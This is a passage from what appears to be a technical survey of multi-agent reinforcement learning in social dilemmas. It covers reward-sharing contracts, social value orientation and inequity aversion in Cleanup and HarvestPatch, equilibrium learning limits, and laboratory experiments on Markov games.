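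The fishery does not meet their definition of a dilemma. If agent 1 takes, restraint by agent 2 lowers the total from 6 to 5, so no exchange can make restraint the best action in every case. An exchange can still make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but for γ = (0.9, 0.2) agent 2 needs w = 1, which means keeping no more than half of its reward. Agent 2 has no reason to sign this contract, because the transfers cancel out under mutual restraint and it gets 2.5, whereas without a contract both agents take and it gets 3. A payment of 0.4 from agent 1 for each step of restraint would work better. It raises agent 2's value to 3 and leaves agent 1 with 16 instead of 3, although agent 1 must be able to commit to it, like the leader who offered side payments.

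Unequal patience also means that a share of 1/n is no longer guaranteed to be low enough. With γ = (0.9, 0.1) and s = 1/2, both agents receive the same average reward at every step but discount it differently. If agent 1 restrains, agent 2 values mutual restraint at 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 and taking at (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so it takes, even though agent 1 values mutual restraint at 20.

### Estimating the self-interest level by training agents

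In a small game, one can calculate s* from the payoffs, but a large Markov game has too many policies to compare. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate s* by training agents. They use the definition from one-shot games, but replace actions with policies and payoffs with discounted sums. All agents have the same discount factor.

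The experiments used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches, and each apple gives a reward of 1. Apples regrow faster when more remain in the patch, but an empty patch never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, which grow only while the agents keep a river clean enough. Cleaning gives no reward. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent who eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 divided among the other four.

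The training had two stages:

1. A single agent learned the environment, and further agents joined one at a time, each keeping its whole reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare.
2. The full group continued training while the share s fell step by step to 1/n. Each agent had its own policy and learned it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

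Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test. If agents abandon a selfish equilibrium at some value of s, that equilibrium has probably ceased to be stable. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds and identified the value of s with the highest average total reward. Their estimate of s* is the largest s whose average was not significantly worse. These were the averages near the threshold:

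| Share kept, s | Weight w on each other agent | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

The researchers concluded that s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 and below 0.29 in Clean Up. In one recorded run of Clean Up after this training, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its reward came entirely from its share of what the others picked.

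Willis and colleagues tested whether each environment was a social dilemma by reducing it to a much smaller game, in which each agent chooses between trained policies classified as cooperative or defecting. They ran 225 episodes for each possible number of cooperators to find the average reward for each choice, given how many others cooperate. In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the total reward, but each agent did better by defecting. Clean Up also met the definition of a social dilemma. Externality Mushrooms did not, because the total reward was highest with one defector, and exchanging rewards had not helped there either.

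### What the estimate owes to the training

The estimate assumes that all agents prefer to cooperate when the total reward is high. For the smaller game, the researchers checked this preference directly, but only between two sets of policies. A policy outside both sets could do better than either. The small game can therefore show that agents have an incentive to defect, but not that cooperation is an equilibrium of the full game.

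The threshold also depends on where training starts. When agents who had learned alone went straight into the full group, they learned to cooperate even at a share slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues interpret the lower value as the level at which agents can also escape a selfish equilibrium, which is a reasonable aim for a contract. But that value depends on how a particular algorithm moves between policies, while the definition concerns only which policies are best. In the main procedure, agents with a lower s had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the improvement. Agents who kept their whole reward in the comparison runs did not learn to cooperate, which makes this explanation less likely.

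With five seeds, the choice of statistical threshold also matters. In Clean Up, the average at s = 0.29 was worse than the best average (p = 0.06), which the researchers counted as significant because their threshold was 0.1. Under the more common threshold of 0.05, their rule would have put Clean Up in the same range as Commons Harvest, so the apparent difference between the two environments is weak evidence that one is harder.

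The standard for full cooperation is the result the algorithm achieved, which may be far below the best possible result. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a fully shared reward collected fewer apples than one agent alone. They would all have done better if six of them had stayed out of the way while the seventh picked. In Externality Mushrooms, eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, so even a selfish agent gains from it in the long run. Agents who trained in the full group from the start did not discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. An observer might have mistaken their failure to learn what was best for them for a conflict of interest.

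The discount factor affects the result too. In the fishery with equally patient agents, mutual restraint needs no exchange if their discount factor is at least 1/3. At 0.25, each agent can keep at most two thirds of its reward, and at 0.2 at most half. The rewards and transitions are the same in all three cases, so a self-interest level estimated from agents with one discount factor may be wrong for agents with another.

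## Learning agents with social preferences in HarvestPatch and Cleanup

Contracts for exchanging rewards assume that each agent cares only about its own reward. A designer can instead leave the rewards unchanged and train agents whose utilities depend on what the others receive. McKee and colleagues did this in 2020 with 2,760 agents in each of two environments. Their results are often cited as evidence that a mixture of social preferences helps a group cooperate. The results provide less evidence about equilibrium, because the agents maximise utility U_i while the researchers measured success by the reward r_i, and nobody tested whether an agent could gain by deviating.

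### Two altruists and one apple

McKee and colleagues took the idea from interdependence theory, which Kelley and Thibaut set out in 1978. The theory's given matrix is the one-shot version of the game with payoffs in rewards, and its effective matrix is the same version with payoffs in utilities.

Players who act on the effective matrix can face problems that the given matrix does not have. Suppose two agents can each reach for a single apple. An agent who reaches alone gets 1, and if both or neither reach, both get 0. Two pure altruists, who each count only the other's reward, have an equilibrium in which neither reaches, and others in which one of them eats the apple but places no value on it. Two selfish agents may both reach and get nothing. If one agent is altruistic and the other selfish, one of them gets the apple in every pure equilibrium.

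Kelley and Thibaut observed that when one person acts for a second person's benefit, the second often does better by following their own given payoffs than by being equally generous. This is the theoretical reason to expect mixed groups to do well.

### A target for the division of reward

McKee and colleagues give each agent a social value orientation, θ_SVO, which is the angle that represents its preferred division of reward. The actual division also has an angle,

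θ(R) = arctan(mean reward of the others / r_i),

and the agent's utility is

U_i = r_i − w·|θ_SVO − θ(R)|.

An angle of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° means it gets nothing while the others get something. The weight w determines how much missing its target lowers the agent's utility.

Suppose five agents receive R = (6, 1, 1, 0, 2). Agents 2 to 5 average 1, so agent 1's angle is arctan(1/6), which is 9.5° or 0.165 radians. If its orientation is 75° (1.309 radians) and w = 0.2, its utility is 6 − 0.2 × 1.144 = 5.77. If the angles were measured in degrees, the same w would make the penalty 57 times as large.

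The formula has two consequences that are not clear from the names of the orientations. An agent at 0° is slightly competitive because it loses utility when the others get anything, unlike the standard agent with U_i = r_i. The angle also depends only on the proportions of the rewards, so five agents at 45° are all exactly on target whether each gets 100 apples or one.

No other shared orientation between 0° and 90° can satisfy the whole group. For example, at 75°, each agent is satisfied only if the others' average reward is 3.7 times its own. Adding up this condition for all five agents makes the group's total reward equal to 3.7 times itself, which is possible only if the total is zero.

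### The environments and the training

Both environments are grids in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Each agent sees only a 15 by 15 window around itself. Agents can punish each other by firing a beam, which gives a reward of -1 to the agent that fires it and -50 to the agent it hits.

HarvestPatch works like Commons Harvest, with separate patches of apples on a 24 by 26 grid. Eating the last apple of a patch is like taking in the fishery, except that it destroys only that patch, not the whole stock. Cleanup is an earlier version of Clean Up. Apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, which earns no reward and requires leaving the orchard.

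Each population had 30 agents. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five to play episodes of 1,000 steps, with 100 groups playing in parallel. The agents learned with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of future utility. Each environment had 12 homogeneous populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°, and 80 heterogeneous populations. The orientations in each heterogeneous population came from a normal distribution with one of five means and one of four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°.

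The researchers set w to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup because these values gave the highest returns in trial populations of altruists. They did not tune it separately for the other populations.

### Returns and equality

The table gives mean collective returns, with standard deviations in brackets. Equality is 1 if all agents receive the same positive reward and 0 if one agent receives everything.

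| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
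| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1,938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, selfish populations failed because none of their agents kept the river clean. Altruistic populations did much better, and mixed populations whose social preferences averaged 75° collected more than three times as much as the altruistic ones. In HarvestPatch, the altruistic populations collected the most.

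Most of the altruists did the unselfish work, and a small minority specialised in eating the apples, as in the equilibria where one of two altruists takes the apple. McKee and colleagues did not expect this and concluded that total reward is a poor measure of success on its own, so they also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in homogeneous ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2 respectively (p = 0.02).

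In HarvestPatch, the populations at 45° divided their apples almost equally but collected only slightly more than the selfish populations. This is consistent with the formula, under which equal shares satisfy the agents completely even when the patch is depleted.

### How much diversity contributed

Altruists at 90° and mixed populations averaging 75° differ in both their average orientation and the spread around it. No homogeneous population had an orientation of 75°, so the results don't show which difference mattered. The study tested both mixed and homogeneous populations only at an average of 45°. Mixed populations with that average collected 764.1 in HarvestPatch, compared with 665.9 for homogeneous ones, and 6.3 in Cleanup, compared with 1.1. Both differences are small compared with the differences between populations with different average orientations.

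Within the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations was associated with higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average orientation was also high (p = 0.03). There was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30). A high average orientation therefore has much stronger support as an explanation than diversity does.

To see how preferences affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each environment. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher orientations were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch and to keep their distance from other agents, which spreads the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and more often went to the river while apples were still in view. Because the researchers chose both populations for their high returns, these patterns may not hold in less successful ones.

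### Envy, guilt and remembered rewards

Cleanup and the original version of Harvest come from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Their agents care about the gaps between rewards:

U_i = r_i − [α/(n − 1)] × (total by which others are ahead of i) − [β/(n − 1)] × (total by which i is ahead of others).

The α term is a simple model of envy, and the β term is a simple model of guilt. Their best results used α = 5 and β = 0.05. With rewards of (6, 1, 1, 0, 2), agent 1 is ahead by 20 in total, so its utility is 6 − 0.25 = 5.75. Agent 4 is behind by 10 in total, so its utility is −12.5. If agent 4 pays 1 to fine agent 1, agent 4's reward becomes −1 and agent 1's becomes −44, but agent 4's utility rises to about −10.3. Envy can therefore make it worthwhile for an agent to punish another even when doing so lowers its own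 reward.

In the experiments, guilt increased cooperation in Cleanup, but envy did not. In Harvest, envy helped more than guilt, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough to increase cooperation, because it punished other agents as they overharvested.

Agents seldom eat at exactly the same moment, so comparing rewards at a single step would make almost every apple look like an injustice. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which update according to

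e_j at step t = γλ × (e_j at step t − 1) + r_j at step t,

where λ, like γ, determines how quickly old rewards fade. McKee and colleagues use the same smoothing to calculate θ(R).

This makes utility depend on history. Suppose γλ = 0.9 and w = 0.2, and an agent with an orientation of 45° eats an apple now. If the others averaged one apple at the previous step and the agent ate none, its utility is 0.99. If the agent ate an apple at the previous step and the others ate none, its utility is 0.84. The map and the agents' actions can be the same in both cases, so U_i is not a function of only the current state and joint action, which the standard definition requires it to be.

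Without this smoothing, the preference would have little effect. With w = 0.2 and angles in radians, the penalty at any step is at most 0.31, so even a pure altruist would gain at that step from an apple worth 1. With smoothing, the apple distorts the division for many steps. If the others' smoothed average stays at 0.5, one apple adds about 3.1 to an altruist's total penalties, before discounting, so the altruist has a reason to leave it alone.

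Adding all the smoothed rewards to the state makes utility Markovian again. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe these rewards. McKee and colleagues describe only the 15 by 15 window as an observation, so an agent may be penalised for a division of apples that it cannot see. The agent's network has a memory, but it cannot record what happened outside the window.

### The 2023 follow-up

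Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the target angle with a weighted sum and dropped the smoothing:

U_i = r_i cos θ_SVO + (mean reward of the others) sin θ_SVO.

For agent 1 in the earlier example, who receives 6 while the others average 1, the two formulas give:

| Orientation | 2020 formula, w = 0.2 | 2023 formula |
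|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.97 | 6 |
| 45° | 5.88 | 4.95 |
| 75° | 5.77 | 2.52 |
| 90° | 5.72 | 1 |

The 2023 utility is an ordinary function of the current rewards, so with finitely many states and full observation, Fink's theorem applies directly to the game in utilities. An agent at 0° now values only its own reward. Dividing the utility by cos θ_SVO gives the others' mean reward a weight of tan θ_SVO relative to the agent's own, so the weight of 1 that agent 2 needed in the fishery corresponds to 45°. In a group of five, an agent weighs every other agent's reward as heavily as its own when tan θ_SVO = 4, at about 76°. Five such agents have identical utilities and form a team. Under this formula, an average of 75° is close to what a designer would choose to maximise total reward, with or without diversity.

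Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with different orientations and then stopped their learning. They then trained a selfish agent to respond to these agents and tested it with partners it had not trained with. They used Externality Mushrooms and two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt in which agents collect resources before each encounter. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. In Stag Hunt, cooperation gives the highest reward, but only if both players cooperate.

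Agents with different orientations behaved differently. In Stag Hunt, the selfish agent trained against diverse partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against most defectors. On a scale from the worst agent to the best, it scored 0.876 with new partners, compared with 0.856 for an agent trained against selfish partners. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, training against diverse partners gave lower scores than training against selfish ones. The scores are averages of only three training runs, so the evidence that diversity helps with unfamiliar partners is weak.

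The effective matrix suggests why the method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 5 from defecting against a cooperator, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from cooperating alone. In a single encounter, whatever its partner does, an agent whose orientation is above 33.7° gets more utility from cooperating, and an agent at 0° gets more from defecting. The orientations were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, so every agent had a dominant action and little reason to adapt to its partner. A selfish agent does best against partners who never adapt by defecting every time, and the selfish agent learned to do this.

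### Later work on the same dilemmas

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, object that smoothing looks backwards, which causes problems when rewards are very random. They apply a utility function to each agent's discounted future rewards, R_j, instead. For positive values it is

(Σ w_j R_j^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, the utility is a weighted sum of future rewards, which ignores inequality unless the weights differ. Wei and colleagues say this happens at ρ = 0, but their formula gives it at ρ = 1. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, future rewards of 4 and 1 are worth 1.6, less than the 2.5 they would be worth if split equally. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents collected more and shared it more equally than selfish or inequity-averse agents.

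Judging fairness only by expected future rewards creates a different problem. Suppose two agents agree that one will eat during the first half of an episode and the other during the second. At the start, the plan looks fair to both. Halfway through, the agent that has already eaten expects nothing more, so the plan looks as unfair as possible to it. An agent needs to remember past rewards to recognise that it has had its turn.

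Specialisation also appears in newer work. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) trained four agents in Cleanup to maximise a collective objective. One agent monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. A training method that adjusts for conflicts between individual and collective goals gave the worst-off agent higher returns. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also uses Cleanup, and combines different levels of altruism with an explicit fairness objective.

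*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests language models in open-ended versions of both dilemmas. It measures specialisation by the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the cleaning. If one of five agents does 60 per cent and the others do 10 per cent each, the effective number is 2.5. Frontier models showed some promise, but none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent explained that it could rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on harvesting.

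### What a levelled-off return leaves open

McKee and colleagues report returns "at equilibrium", meaning that the returns have stopped changing much during training. Stable returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives a zero-sum example in which the distance between the agents' policies and the equilibrium grows steadily from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 learning steps, while the return stays at zero.

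The appropriate test is to hold the other agents' policies fixed, train one agent to do as well as it can against them, and record its gain. The sum of these gains over all agents is called NashConv, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. For mutual restraint in the fishery with γ = (0.9, 0.2), agent 1 cannot gain and agent 2 gains 0.5 by taking, so NashConv is 0.5. In a large environment, training may miss the best deviation, so the recorded gain is only a lower bound on the largest possible gain.

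Hughes and colleagues carried out a limited test of this kind. They used Schelling diagrams to plot the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other cooperators. They created cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from gathering apples where few remained, and defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. The diagrams show that an agent gets more reward by defecting. But like the later test by Willis and colleagues, they compare only two kinds of policy, and they do not apply to agents with social preferences.

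For those agents, the test has to use U_i. An altruist who cleans all day may be playing a best response in the game defined by the utilities, even though it could collect far more apples. Conversely, a high total reward does not mean that the agents have high utility. The reported medians fit the collective returns only if those returns are totals over all 30 agents, so 1,552.7 corresponds to about 52 apples per agent. If altruists in HarvestPatch divided these equally, each would miss its target by 45° at every step and lose about 157 over the episode, which would leave it with a utility of about −105 before discounting.

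Each episode also begins by drawing a group of five at random from 30 agents, so an agent learns a policy that does well on average over many possible groups. Even an exact equilibrium of the game that includes this draw need not be an equilibrium for every group. And because each agent sees only part of the grid, its best response may require memory even if the other agents use none.

Without a deviation test, it is hard to say why selfish agents failed. In HarvestPatch, patient selfish agents might have an equilibrium in which they spare the last apples, just as mutual restraint is an equilibrium for patient agents in the fishery, but they may not have found it. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to easier learning, since guilt and envy immediately signal harm that would otherwise appear much later. Social preferences can change the equilibria, the ease of learning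 or both, and returns alone do not separate these effects.

### Learning while the others learn

In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. This is correct only while the others' policies stay fixed, but during training all the policies change at the same time.

In the fishery, suppose that γ_1 = 0.9 and agent 2's probability of restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.3 during training. The value of restraint to agent 1 then falls from 3.64 to 2.74. Taking is worth 3, so agent 1 should switch to taking. But if it learns equally from old and new experience, it will estimate the probability at 0.4 and the value of restraint at 3.13, so it will keep restraining, and more data with the same mix of old and new experience would not correct the mistake.

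Some learning rules converge in special cases. In fictitious play, each player expects its opponent to choose actions as often as it has in the past, and responds to that expectation. As Ozdaglar and colleagues recount, the players' beliefs converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where everyone has the same payoff, but in 1964 Shapley found a game in which they never converge. Ozdaglar and colleagues also review independent learning rules that converge in zero-sum stochastic games. HarvestPatch and Cleanup are not zero-sum, and even identical altruists have different interests, because each wants the reward to go to someone else.

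Garrido-Merchán cites a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell about learning rules in which each agent's update depends on its own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not on the others' payoffs. No such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is smooth and deterministic and does not depend on the past. Rules with some memory and randomness can do better, so the theorem does not exclude all independent learning.

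Another obstacle is specific to games with several states. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state and derive a policy from these estimates. Zinkevich and colleagues found two games that have the same action values at equilibrium, although each game has only one stationary equilibrium and the two equilibria differ. An algorithm that uses only action values therefore cannot find the stationary equilibrium in both games.

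### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker target and easier to reach. An agent's regret is the amount by which the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have outperformed the policies it used, given what the others did in each episode. Suppose every agent's average regret is at most ε, and one past episode is drawn at random for everyone to reuse their policies from. An agent who ignores the draw and commits to some other policy gains at most ε on average, because the most it could gain is its average regret. The random draw is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

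Standard algorithms guarantee low regret in one-shot games. This is harder in a Markov game because a different policy would also have led to different states, and the other agents' changing policies affect how often each state would have occurred. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) appears to give the first independent algorithm that handles this difficulty in general discounted games in less than exponential time. Its agents do not communicate, share random numbers or see each other's policies.

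The algorithm updates behaviour at early steps of an episode slowly and behaviour at later steps quickly. Early actions determine which situations arise later, so slow changes there keep the later learning problems stable. For episodes of H steps, the error after T episodes shrinks in proportion to

T^(−3/(3H+1)).

To apply this to a game without end, Yorulmaz and colleagues ignore everything after a horizon beyond which discounting makes the remaining costs negligible. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the target error is ε, the horizon is

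log(2/[(1 − γ)ε]) / log(1/γ), rounded up.

| Discount factor | Horizon for ε = 0.1 | Factor by which episodes increase to halve the error at that horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 51 | about 3 × 10^15 |

For a fixed discount factor, the required number of episodes grows quasi-polynomially as ε shrinks, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The table shows that patient agents can still need far more episodes than is feasible. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 757 steps, close to the length of an episode in HarvestPatch.

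Yorulmaz and colleagues use one discount factor for all players, but their theorem for finite episodes lets each player have its own costs at every step. One can therefore discount each player's costs with its own γ_i. The most patient player then determines the horizon, so in a game between a patient and an impatient agent, the patient one slows learning for both.

These figures assume that after each episode, every agent learns the exact value of each of its actions. Agents that observe only their own states, actions and costs have to visit every state often enough to estimate these values, which is hard in environments that can collapse. When both fishing agents usually take, they almost never see a healthy stock at step 20, so they learn very little about the value of restraint there.

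### Limits on any algorithm

A better algorithm may not remove the difficulty. Daskalakis and colleagues' hardness result concerned stationary coarse correlated equilibria. Yorulmaz and colleagues study a more permissive target, a list of policy profiles from which the agents draw one at random, with policies that may depend on the step number. They prove that, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a list if the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. They assume that a standard problem in the class PPAD takes exponential time, which most researchers find plausible but nobody has proved. The result applies even to a central computer that knows the whole game, so lack of communication is not the only obstacle.

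The proof converts a one-shot game into a Markov game of H steps in which any suitable list would reveal a Nash equilibrium of the original game. After step H, play enters a state where nothing more happens, so the game becomes an infinite discounted game. A short list helps to reveal the equilibrium because a deviating player is allowed to remember its opponent's early actions. It can use them to work out which profile the agents drew and respond to that profile for the rest of the game.

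The theorem concerns the hardest games, so it does not show that learning is slow in Cleanup. But a general guarantee for independent learners would need additional assumptions about the game. The actor-critic training of McKee and colleagues also has no regret guarantee. Even if it had one, the guarantee would apply when an episode is drawn at random from the whole of training and every agent uses its policy from that episode, whereas researchers normally evaluate the final policies.

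We may also learn very little from knowing that agents have reached a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the fishery with γ = (0.9, 0.2), agent 2 takes at the first step in every such equilibrium. But with γ = (0.9, 0.5), mutual restraint and mutual taking are both coarse correlated equilibria, so agent 1's value can be anywhere from 3 to 20.

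## People and language models playing for stated payoffs

McKee and colleagues knew the utility function of every agent they trained because they wrote it. When people play a Markov game for money, the experimenter sets only the reward r_i, and U_i = r_i is a hypothesis about what the players value. The same is true when a language model is given a payoff table in its instructions. The hypothesis is hard to test on its own because players' choices also depend on how they discount the future and what they expect the other players to do.

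### Whether people respond only to the state

Economists who apply Markov games to real markets usually assume that firms play a Markov perfect equilibrium, partly because policies with memory allow so many equilibria. The fishery would be a poor test of this assumption. A player who shows restraint while the stock is healthy may be following a stationary policy, or may intend to punish the first offence forever. The two policies look the same in play because the first offence destroys the stock anyway. Testing the assumption requires a game whose state leaves out some of the past.

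*An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) studies a game in which two people share a resource that grows if they leave it alone. They can reach the efficient outcome with strategies that punish past overuse, but not with equilibrium strategies that depend only on the size of the resource (Markov strategies). Vespa found that cooperation was difficult. Even when it would have paid well, the most common behaviour fitted an equilibrium in Markov strategies, although these strategies became less common as the gains from cooperation rose.

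Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, tested the Markov assumption by having subjects build up a durable public good. In one version, subjects could also take contributions back out. The Markov perfect equilibrium predicts a smaller stock when withdrawals are possible, while the most efficient equilibrium with memory predicts a larger one, because the threat of withdrawals can discipline free riders. Subjects built up a smaller stock when they could make withdrawals, as the Markov perfect equilibrium predicts.

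Players use memory more in other games. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, added a changing state to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that subjects tended to cooperate conditionally. Subjects responded to the state alone more often when Vespa and Wilson removed one of the ways the players affected each other or gave the game a richer set of states, but not when they added a little noise. In a later experiment, Vespa and Wilson (2019) changed only the rule that moves the game between states, and subjects adjusted as predicted by theories in which players use memory. The Markov assumption therefore seems to describe some games well, but an analyst can't assume it holds in another game without checking.

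### An entry game with known payoffs

Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, measured the error that results when an analyst uses the assumption and it is wrong. They set the payoffs of a game, had 250 students play it, and then estimated the payoffs from the students' choices, as they would with data on real firms.

Two firms start in a market. While both are in it, each chooses a low or a high quantity. A firm earns A from the low quantity and 2A from the high one, and loses B = 0.6 if its rival chooses high. A firm alone in the market earns 2A. Each firm in the market then draws a random scrap value between 0 and 1 and decides whether to leave and collect it. A firm outside can come back for a fee of C = 0.15 plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Each firm sees only its own draws. The games had a random length and a discount factor of 0.8, and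 each unit of payoff was worth 25 cents.

In the Markov perfect equilibrium, both firms always choose the high quantity. They would do better by colluding on the low quantity, and the threat of returning to high quantities makes collusion an equilibrium for A = 0.05 and A = 0.25, but not for A = 0.40. In the two treatments where collusion was an equilibrium, about half the subjects tried it in the first period. Slightly more than a quarter of subjects tried it with a partner who did the same, which is about what random pairing would produce. These attempts soon broke down, and successful collusion made up only about 12 per cent of all choices.

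The estimation used entry and exit decisions but not quantities. It had two steps:

1. Count how often firms were in the market at the next step, for each of the four combinations of own and rival position.
2. Find the A, B and C for which the equilibrium model comes closest to those four frequencies.

Firms that collude are more willing to share a market, so the estimator treats collusion as weak competition and underestimates B. The analyst also can't detect steady collusion from entry and exit data, because firms that never punish each other behave the same way whenever they reach the same state. To separate this error from others, Salz and Vespa ran a second version of each treatment, in which subjects made no quantity choice and automatically received the profits that result when both firms choose high quantities.

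| True A | Quantity choice | Estimated A | Estimated B (true value 0.6) | Estimated C (true value 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | yes | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | yes | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Collusion lowered the estimates of B. But even where nobody could collude, the estimates were about a third of the true value for B and about three times the true value or more for C.

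Salz and Vespa call the main cause inertia. Subjects in the market stayed more often than the equilibrium predicts, and subjects outside it entered less often. With A = 0.05 and a quantity choice, a firm alone in the market stayed 76 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 46 per cent. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it would make firms more likely to be in the market whether they started inside or outside it.

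The mistake cost little. A firm that should leave for any scrap value above 0.46 but waits for 0.76 forgoes an average of 0.3²/2 = 0.045 units, or about one cent, per decision (taking its later prospects as given). Even a mistake this small can triple an estimated entry fee, because the estimator treats every departure from the optimum as information about payoffs.

Adding a perceived cost of switching to the model brought the estimates much closer to the truth. This cost could be a real part of utility, in which case U_i differs from r_i, or it could stand for a cautious rule of thumb that people use when the right threshold is hard to calculate. Salz and Vespa acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

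They also used the estimates from one treatment to predict another. When they used estimates from A = 0.40 to predict A = 0.25, the predicted value of a firm was wrong by 38 per cent with a quantity choice and 41 per cent without, so collusion was not the problem. With estimates from A = 0.05, the errors exceeded 300 per cent, and the model wrongly predicted that firms would never leave. When the researchers isolated the error in B by supplying suitable values of A and C, predictions were never wrong by more than 24 per cent, and collusion caused at most a third of the error it could have caused. This last comparison supports their conclusion that ignoring collusion did modest harm, but it is weaker evidence of the accuracy a real analyst could expect, since nobody would supply A and C. Salz and Vespa accordingly warn in the abstract of the published version that inertia "can lead to large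 prediction errors".

### The same choices from different discount factors

Salz and Vespa supplied the estimator with the discount factor, 0.8, which could not have been estimated from the choices. If everyone plays the Markov perfect equilibrium exactly in the treatment with A = 0.25, the payoffs in each row of the following table produce the same four choice probabilities. For example, a firm facing a rival stays with probability 0.60 in every row.

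| Assumed discount factor | A | B | C | Chance of staying against a rival if A falls to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

A firm decides whether to stay by comparing the scrap value with the discounted gain from being in the market at the next step. Its choices reveal this discounted gain, but large profits with heavy discounting can produce the same gain as small profits with light discounting. The entry fee is the same in all rows because a firm pays it immediately. As the last column shows, analysts who assume different discount factors would agree perfectly about the existing market but disagree about what a fall in profits would do to it.

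This is a general problem, and it already arises with one agent. Suppose that an agent's choices reveal the total value Q(s, a) of each action, and let V(s) be the value of a state. For any other discount factor g, define a new utility

U′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − g E[V(s′)].

Adding the future value, discounted by g, back to U′ gives the same Q, so an agent with utility U′ and discount factor g makes the same choices in every state. Magnac and Thesmar, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), worked out what an economist has to assume to infer the discount factor from choices. One way is to find something that changes the agent's future but not its current utility. In the laboratory, an experimenter can do this by changing the chance that the game continues without changing any payments.

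The result is consistent with the axioms under which an agent's preferences determine its reward up to scale, because those preferences cover every lottery over histories, while a record of play contains only choices from the few lotteries that one environment offers.

### Money and the utility of money

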